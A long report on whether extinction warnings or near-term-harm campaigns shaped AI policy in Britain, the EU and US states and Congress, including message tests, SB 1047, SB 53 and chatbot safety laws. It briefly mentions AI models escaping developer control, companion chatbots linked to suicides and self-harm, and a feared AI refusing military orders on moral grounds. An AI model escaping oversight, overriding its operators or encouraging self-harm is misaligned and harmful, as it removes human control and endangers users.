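The people who ran these tests have an interest in the answer. Seismic's partners on the paper were the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All three organisations work on persuading the public or policymakers, so a finding that campaigns need better communication suits them. But Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, and they reported that most other people were different. The Climate Emergency Fund, one of Social Change Lab's donors, had by mid-2026 directed more than a third of that year's grants to groups organising around data centres and AI,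 so a result that put the environment first was welcome there. Advance registration limits how far researchers' hopes can affect the analysis, but it doesn't stop them from writing a better argument for one harm than for another.

The LessWrong essay that supplied the index scores argues for leading with near-term harms, and it is not always exact. It attributes to Trippenbach and colleagues the idea that extinction leaves no victim to rescue, which is not one of their three barriers. It also compares about 300 people at a PauseAI march in London with more than 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre. Marching takes much more effort than signing a petition, so the comparison is weak evidence of which cause had more committed supporters.

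Participants in all these experiments read for a few minutes and answered soon afterwards. The lab told donors in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that its plans could fail because messages that work in controlled settings might not produce real mobilisation. News also affects the results. The British trial coincided with a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to make fake nude images. Participants' written answers that week showed a surge of anger about child safety. Both message tests came before the widely reported extinction warning of September 2026, and messages about extinction might score differently now.

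There is particularly little American evidence about action. Seismic asked Americans what would make them act but gave them no action to take. Social Change Lab gave people a petition, but its participants were British. Boffa and colleagues counted petition signatures in three countries, including the United States, but their study was about work and did not compare that framing with extinction.

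The average response across the public may also be the wrong measure for a movement. About 1,000 people came to PauseAI's rally in November 2026, far too small a share of the population to show up in any of these surveys. A message that bores 95% of people but persuades the other 5% to spend their weekends protesting would do badly in a MaxDiff test and could still build a protest group. The average matters much more for a campaign that wants millions of voters to rank AI higher. ControlAI needs to know what persuades politicians, and no one has run these tests on them.

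Neither test followed people long enough to see whether concern about one danger spreads to another. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it does, and argue that public pressure over harms like suicides linked to chatbots could produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also help with catastrophic risk. They admit that the pressure could equally lead to nothing more than age limits for chatbots. To find out whether concern spreads, researchers would have to recruit people through a campaign about jobs or children, then ask them a year later what they thought about superintelligence and whether they had done anything about it.

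## What warnings of catastrophe changed in policy

Message tests measure how people respond after reading for a few minutes. Politicians are also influenced by companies, party leaders and the news, so a warning that doesn't interest most voters could still change a law. Since 2023, Britain has set up a government institute to test AI for dangerous abilities, the EU has regulated general-purpose AI, and three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk. The AI safety community had asked for measures like these, but it is harder to tell whether its warnings led to them.

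### How to judge influence

A warning can affect policy by putting a subject on the agenda, shaping the text of a measure, or helping a measure survive opposition. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) applies a similar sequence of agenda-setting, drafting and decision to EU law. A European Commission white paper counts as agenda-setting, and a formal proposal counts as drafting.

A warning can succeed at one point and fail at the next. A prime minister, for example, can quote a warning of extinction and then decline to regulate. Each point also requires different evidence. To find out whether a warning changed the agenda, one can compare what officials wrote before and after it, and check whether they met the people who gave it. Influence on a text shows in its definitions and duties. The best evidence about a measure's survival is what sponsors, governors and ministers said when they decided,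 though politicians choose their public reasons with an audience in mind.

Each measure could also have come about without any campaign, because of a new product like ChatGPT, a cyberattack, company lobbying or a leader's hope of being remembered.

### Britain's summit

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation that dealt with existential risk in part of one sentence. It gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biosecurity risks as examples of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team would monitor. In the next paragraph, the government wrote that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating a certain degree of risk.

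Two months later, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This must be the CAIS statement, which was published six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the magazine's two sources may have merged two conversations. The joint statement still shows that existential risk was on his agenda before the CAIS statement was published, though after FLI's pause letter.

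When Sunak announced a global summit in June, he already had advisers who took the danger seriously, Clarke (2023) reported for Politico in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times in April that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy the human race. The government then appointed him to chair its new AI taskforce. It had first intended the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability, and the emphasis on safety came with Hogarth. CAIS became one of the taskforce's partners. Yoshua Bengio became an adviser, and David Krueger, who says he initiated the CAIS statement, became one of its researchers.

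The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, also had access to Downing Street, where it presented a paper on regulating the most advanced models to an audience that included Sunak's special advisers on AI. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), its response to the white paper, welcomed the idea that the large models behind chatbots might need their own rules, and noted that concern about risks to society had grown since March.

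These contacts make it likely that the safety community influenced the taskforce, but they don't show that lobbying changed the prime minister's mind, because several of the appointments came after he had taken an interest. Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Clarke that think tanks like his had petitioned the government for years, and he doubted they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit, urged effective altruists to join the government but cautioned that hyping the apocalypse did not usually work on policymakers. A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced its policy.

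The best evidence of what persuaded Sunak is a speech he gave on 26 October, a week before the summit. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) begins with AI-assisted weapons, terrorism and crime, then turns to the loss of control over superintelligence "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". Sunak read out the whole CAIS statement, but he also told people not to lose sleep over this risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he was acting anyway because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". Extinction was on the agenda largely because of who had signed the statement, which is what CAIS had relied on.

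Ambition also played a part. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, saw the summit as an attempt at global leadership and gave Sunak credit for trying. Titcomb (2023), in *‘This is his climate change’*, described experts who were helping him secure a legacy. A wish for prestige would explain why Britain held a summit on AI, but not why the summit was about catastrophic risk, since one on jobs or medicine could also have brought prestige.

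### What the summit and institute produced

Sunak's speech also shows the limits of the warnings' influence. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. PauseAI had hoped governments would go further and use a summit to agree on a pause.

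Before the meeting, Sunak pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He largely succeeded. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, acknowledged the potential for serious and even catastrophic harm. It did not mention extinction, and it imposed no duties, which made it easier for governments to agree, as in the UN weapons talks.

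Companies also agreed to give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found that the agreement had few details. British officials had asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which would have let them inspect the models more deeply. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials later admitted in private that asking had been a mistake, TIME reported. The two sides settled for tests through a chat interface. The companies promised not to keep logs of the tests, so that they could not adjust their models to pass.

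By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It had £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its staff tested whether models could help with biological or chemical attacks and whether they could escape their creators' control. But it often kept its results secret and had no power to delay a release. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said the science was too weak to rule out every danger.

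A warning of extinction therefore helped to create a permanent public body that studies loss of control, a subject that had earlier received part of a sentence in a white paper. The warning did not lead to a law. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and the lawmakers who have signed ControlAI's statement since then are still asking it to keep that promise.

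### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the UK government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start.

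The government dropped harms that concern the AI ethics community, even though the change in name looks like a retreat from existential risk. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days after the renaming, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) cited Bengio's international report on AI safety and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

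The government dropped bias as a topic because it wanted to talk about crime, defence and economic growth, not because it wanted to work on extinction. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Unlike discrimination, loss of control fitted under the heading of security. Critics who say extinction warnings distract from present harms can still point to this decision. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that existential concerns often eclipsed the harms of corporate control over AI.

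### General-purpose AI in the EU

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring, credit or policing. The draft largely missed general-purpose models, like the one later used in ChatGPT, because they have no single use. FLI had urged the Commission in a 2020 letter to plan for more general systems, but the letter seems to have had little effect on the first draft.

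General-purpose AI entered the text while national governments and the European Parliament were revising it. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the governments' negotiations, added a clause that mostly exempted such systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates Tegmark's testimony on the subject to March 2022. Two months later France, which had taken over the chair, proposed duties for the makers of these systems. FLI was arguing for these rules well before ChatGPT, when few politicians had thought about them, so it plausibly had some influence. But the order of events alone does not show how much Tegmark contributed compared with officials, academics, and companies that wanted to pass the duties on to someone else.

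ChatGPT then made the gap in the draft obvious. In spring 2023, AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, also called on the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI, citing biased data and the concentration of power in a few companies, among other reasons. The safety and ethics communities wanted the same extension of the law, a few weeks after quarrelling publicly over FLI's pause letter.

The rules were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should regulate themselves. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. The compromise reached that December requires all makers of general-purpose models to publish some information about them. Makers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including running safety tests and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes this risk when training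 takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The final text reflects the safety community's concerns. An explanatory passage on systemic risk mentions models that copy themselves and control problems connected with alignment, as well as discrimination and disinformation. Warnings about advanced AI probably shaped this passage. There is less reason to think these warnings saved the rules in the last weeks of negotiation, since Parliament had many other grounds for holding companies responsible.

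### Two bills in California

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on catastrophic risk. His SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsors included the CAIS Action Fund and Encode.

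*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes one of the main arguments that AI poses an existential risk, describes SB 1047 as "aimed largely" at such risks. That is a fair guess about some sponsors' motives, but the bill defined critical harms as events such as mass deaths from a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. This put it between the near-term and existential framings used in campaigns.

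Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a threshold based on cost would give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he mentioned how many leading AI companies were based in the state. Those companies had lobbied hard over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously accepted an amended version. The AI Now Institute noted that Sam Altman had told Congress regulation was "essential" only 15 months before lobbying against a minor safety provision.

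By his own account, Newsom accepted the bill's premise but rejected its design. A governor who did not want to anger the companies might have said the same, so the message is weak evidence that he was worried, but it does show that he thought it unwise to dismiss the danger in public.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more openness from developers. Wiener rewrote his bill SB 53 to reflect their advice. It requires developers of advanced AI to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

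SB 53 focuses on catastrophe at least as much as SB 1047 did. It defines catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model escaping its developer's control as one cause. The duties changed much more, as Wiener left out the compulsory shutdown capability, the annual audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Most of the remaining duties were to publish and report information, which the largest companies already did in some form. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored it too.

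Both bills were about catastrophe, so the framing is unlikely to explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The second bill's lighter duties and the advice he had commissioned are better explanations. When he signed it, he said California had shown that it could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive. He could have made the same argument about balance for almost any technology.

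### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have a safety policy for preventing critical harm before releasing an advanced model. According to Kiowa County Press, critical harm included killing or badly injuring more than 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage, through large-scale weapons or through crimes committed by AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. She said it built on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind.

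Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Encode had also supported. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers. SB 1047 had included the same idea.

| Measure | Main duties of the largest developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan before training; shutdown capability; annual audits | Veto, September 2024 |
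| SB 53, California | Published safety plans; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Law since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Law from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Law from January 2027 |

The return of audits suggests that SB 1047 had some effect even though it failed. Its supporters had shown legislators across the country detailed proposals, and SB 53 gave other states a version that a governor had already signed. After California acted, New York and Illinois also had reasons to follow that had little to do with extinction, such as consistency and not wanting to be left behind.

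These laws are a small part of what the states do about AI. In 2025, legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills, and 38 states together passed about 100 laws (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*). Most dealt with concrete matters such as consumer protection, children and the government's own use of AI. But SB 53 is more important than a count of laws suggests, because it covers most of the companies that could build the systems campaigners fear.

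### Washington before 2026

Congress listened to the early warnings but did little more. The Senate's AI working group invited Tegmark to one of its forums in October 2023. The group's May 2024 roadmap drew attention for its focus on innovation, but Frazier cited its section on safeguarding against AI risks as a sign of the safety community's influence. Tegmark briefed the House task force on AI about deepfakes in April 2024, and was the first person from an advocacy group to brief it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

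President Trump's return to office in 2025 set back policy on AI risk. President Biden's executive order had focused on managing risk, whereas the new administration wanted to win a race against China and remove rules that might slow American companies, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Campaigners had feared since 2013 that persuading governments of AI's power would encourage a race. The change of policy fits that fear, but commercial success and Chinese competition would also explain it.

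*What Washington Says About AGI* used an AI model to score public statements by members of Congress and found that about 20 of 535 seemed to take human-level AI seriously. The count is rough, because automated scoring can misread a speech and silent members may have private views. Belief in powerful AI can lead to different concerns. Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal were concerned about safety, while Representative Rick Crawford, who also expected very powerful AI, did not discuss existential risk and worried only about losing to a rival.

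By April 2026, worry about AI had spread, but lawmakers focused on different dangers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable that month. One member was alarmed that federal workers might give chatbots sensitive data, and another asked about pornographic images made from someone's likeness. A third feared that an AI system might object on moral grounds and stop American forces from using lethal force. The discussion then turned to larger-scale destruction.

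### The bill and the accord of September 2026

The clearest American case of a warning about extinction reaching lawmakers came that September, when Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan bill on AI safety. Sources told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that a race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported both this and another likely cause, a series of serious cyber incidents that had made lawmakers fear developers were losing control of their models. The account of the negotiators' motives relies on anonymous sources, but it is specific, and Cruz and Thune are Republicans, whose party's president had opposed most AI regulation.

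Coxon's warning came from inside a leading company and coincided with events that made it believable. Warnings from developers had also moved Sunak, soon after ChatGPT astonished the public. Campaigners can repeat an argument for years, but they cannot produce a warning from inside a company or the events that make it believable.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stronger bill that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems showing listed warning signs, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. Supporters of a ban thus had a bill within a year of FLI's statement, but Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

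On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The title is poor evidence of a victory for people who warn about superintelligence, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained. The accord does not stop the companies from building systems that greatly exceed human ability.

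The safety teams and audits in the accord resemble the duties in the state laws. The administration was now asking for them after spending 18 months removing obstacles to AI development. Coxon's warning, the cyber incidents and an approaching election could all have contributed, but it is not possible to tell from the accord which did.

### What officials say and respond to

Almost all of this evidence comes from a few prominent politicians. Surveys of officials are rare, and the most direct ones covered local government. In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked American county, municipal and township officials what AI would do by 2050. Most expected more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%), and 53% saw a threat to American democracy, but 62% also expected benefits for innovation. These officials do not vote on state or federal AI laws, but some will later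 hold higher office.

State legislators had similar concerns before ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 of them in 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Democrats and Republicans barely differed on either question, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

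The same study followed several state bills through debate and found that sponsors sometimes won votes by changing the framing. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on algorithms used in bail decisions first talked about racial bias. When other legislators denied that such bias existed, the supporters argued instead that nobody could see inside the software. The bill passed unanimously, but without its requirement that developers show their tools were free of bias. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily on problems that seem new than on ones the parties already fight over.

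Catastrophic risk has the advantage of not yet being associated with either party, which may help explain how Cruz and Klobuchar could work on the same bill. California's experience also resembles Idaho's in that SB 53 became law only after its author had given up the strongest parts of SB 1047. Unlike in Idaho, however, he kept the catastrophic-risk framing and changed what the bill required.

An experiment on legislators comes closer to measuring cause and effect. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted link clicks and webinar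 registrations.

Compared with the control message, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The ethical and economic framings did equally well. Opening a link does not show that a legislator would vote for a bill, and the researchers did not test a message about extinction. Schiff (2024) named economics, geopolitics and ethics as the three especially prominent framings in American AI policy in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, so extinction was not an obvious choice for a test at the time. Repeating the experiment with an extinction message would show whether legislators' offices open such an email as readily as one about jobs or China.

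## What campaigns on present harms changed in policy

In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that would have prevented California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their laws on catastrophic risk for years. Most of the people who defeated it talked about children, musicians and states' rights. Campaigns on present harms have also led to laws on deepfakes and chatbots, and have stopped or delayed many data centres. AI risk groups took part in several of these efforts but seldom led them.

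### The defeat of the state-law moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's budget bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would disadvantage American developers against China. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

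Opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* gives the fullest account. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, said she had not known the bill contained the provision and would have voted no if she had. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected on child safety grounds. Her state had just passed a law protecting children from AI, and its legislature would not meet again for two years. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, defended states' rights in a letter that 16 other governors signed. The governors supported Trump's aim of American dominance in AI but would not give up the power to protect their citizens.

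Senator Marsha Blackburn said the moratorium could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators and conservatives". Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

Catastrophe was a smaller part of the public argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* that June that a ten-year moratorium was too long when AI was advancing so fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, complained that Blackburn was "focusing on the wrong threats", such as child safety, but thought she was right that Congress should not stop others from doing what it could not do itself.

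Two days before the vote, the moratorium still had a good chance of passing. Blackburn had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, its main defender, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that the compromise did nothing for children or consumers, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. After Steve Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, she withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4.30 am on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted against it.

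The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so the Democrats needed four Republican votes to remove it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already broken with their party, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. The compromise might have won some of them back, so Blackburn's change of mind mattered.

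Bannon's influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely the timing. Thierer blamed a wider "animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans. CalMatters (2025) reported that Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited a coalition ranging from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals. Children's safety groups were prominent in the coalition, and Common Sense Media and Encode had helped lead the letter from 77 organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, also worked against the moratorium.

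AI risk groups therefore contributed organisation and lobbying. The governors, Bannon and the child-safety groups had their own reasons to object and would probably have done so without help. But they might not have persuaded Blackburn in time, because the outcome depended on one senator over two days.

### Attempts to revive it

Republican leaders tried again that November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump had taken no specific public position on the moratorium in July, but now he demanded a single federal standard and suggested putting it in the annual defence bill. Congress left it out of the bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI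 laws except those on child safety.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that neither a president nor a federal agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase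 State AI* (2026)).

### Deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it after cases in schools, including that of Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make nude pictures from her ordinary photographs. Her mother tried for months to get the pictures taken off Snapchat, without success, and then turned to Cruz's office. Melania Trump also campaigned for the bill.

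Unlike the law that the Ban Deepfakes campaign wanted, the act places no duty on companies that develop AI models, and it is much closer to the bills that the National Organization for Women supported. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Woolf that such laws take "multiple tries", and AI risk groups may have helped to keep Congress's attention on the subject. But the bill would very likely have passed without the AI risk groups, because victims, a first lady and senators from both parties supported it.

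### Companion chatbots and the suicide cases

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company that October. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it. Adam Raine died that April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill.

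In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a user could reasonably think otherwise. For users they know to be children, companies must also give a reminder every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. Like SB 1047, it failed for being too strong, even though it was about children.

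The Raines and Garcia testified in Congress in September 2025, and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the next month. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 as bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The vote was 22 to 0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" when speaking to Fox News (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

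There was no such agreement on the remedy. Civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Ambrose (2026) argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy measures that had already failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. The House passed its own children's online safety package in June. A Senate committee then approved four rival measures, and several senators dismissed the House version as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

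In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act already covered some chatbots, such as those that let users share material with one another. It cited Setzer's death and chatbots that imitated two dead British teenagers. Private conversations with some other chatbots remained outside the act. In early 2026, after people used Grok to make fake nude images, the government promised to apply the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. By then ControlAI had shifted its campaigning from deepfakes to superintelligence.

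Parents and their lawyers did the most to bring about these measures, and the AI risk movement gained more from their campaign than it contributed. Encode and other AI risk groups also work on child safety, but the lawsuits and testimony would have happened without them. FLI put Garcia in its Protect What's Human campaign in February 2026, after California had acted.

### Opposition to data centres

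Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, tracks how many projects local opponents block or delay.

| Period | Value of US projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | At least 142 |
| 2025 | $156 billion | 396 at the end of the year |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 843 |

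These totals combine cancelled projects with postponed ones that developers may still build. Opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the first $64 billion outright, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The number of affected projects fell from at least 75 in the first quarter of 2026 to 45 in the second. But those 45 made up more than half of the large developments the group had begun tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

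State governments then took up the issue. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it did not exempt a project at a former mill (Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*). In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide halt, which suspends some environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Her office said it would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit (Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and voted against data centres in all but one (Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and five of its towns approved outright bans.

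None of these measures regulates AI itself, so any slowdown in AI development would be a side effect. State proposals have dealt with where data centres are built and how much electricity and water they use. New York's order applies equally to a data centre used to train the most powerful models and one used to store videos, and a company can respond by building in another state.

Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill announced in March 2026, is the clearest attempt to connect present harms with existential risk. It would halt data center construction until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Regulators would have to check that a product did not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Other conditions for lifting the moratorium concern jobs, electricity bills and the climate. The bill would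 also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Its findings quote both FLI's pause letter and its Statement on Superintelligence.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill in June but made a different case for it. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites surveillance of Americans by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. Congress has not passed the bill. AI risk groups contributed much of its reasoning, but the local campaigns that made it politically useful had begun without them.

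### Whether near-term laws lead to broader ones

Some campaigners expect laws on present harms to open the way to rules on catastrophic risk. Their best evidence is the defeat of the state-law moratorium. Its opponents used arguments about children and musicians to preserve the states' power to regulate AI in general, and three months later Newsom used that power to sign SB 53. New York adopted rules for AI companions in May 2025 and the RAISE Act that December, which also fits the expected order, but the RAISE Act was already before the legislature in May.

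California did not follow that order. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risks, two weeks before he signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. The chatbot law therefore could not have helped SB 53 pass.

Cruz's record is also hard to reconcile with the claim. He sponsored the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, and within weeks he was defending a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. He negotiated an AI safety bill in 2026, but deepfakes were not among the reported reasons for it.

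Hawley and Blumenthal introduced two AI bills about a month apart. The first, in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to federal testing for dangers that include loss of control. The second, the GUARD Act, dealt with children and chatbots, and only that bill won a unanimous committee vote. Both senators had been working on licences for advanced AI since 2023, so their concern about it did not begin with chatbots. Bannon's concern also had earlier roots. He signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence three months after the Senate vote, but he had already written the foreword to a book by Joe Allen about machines replacing humanity.

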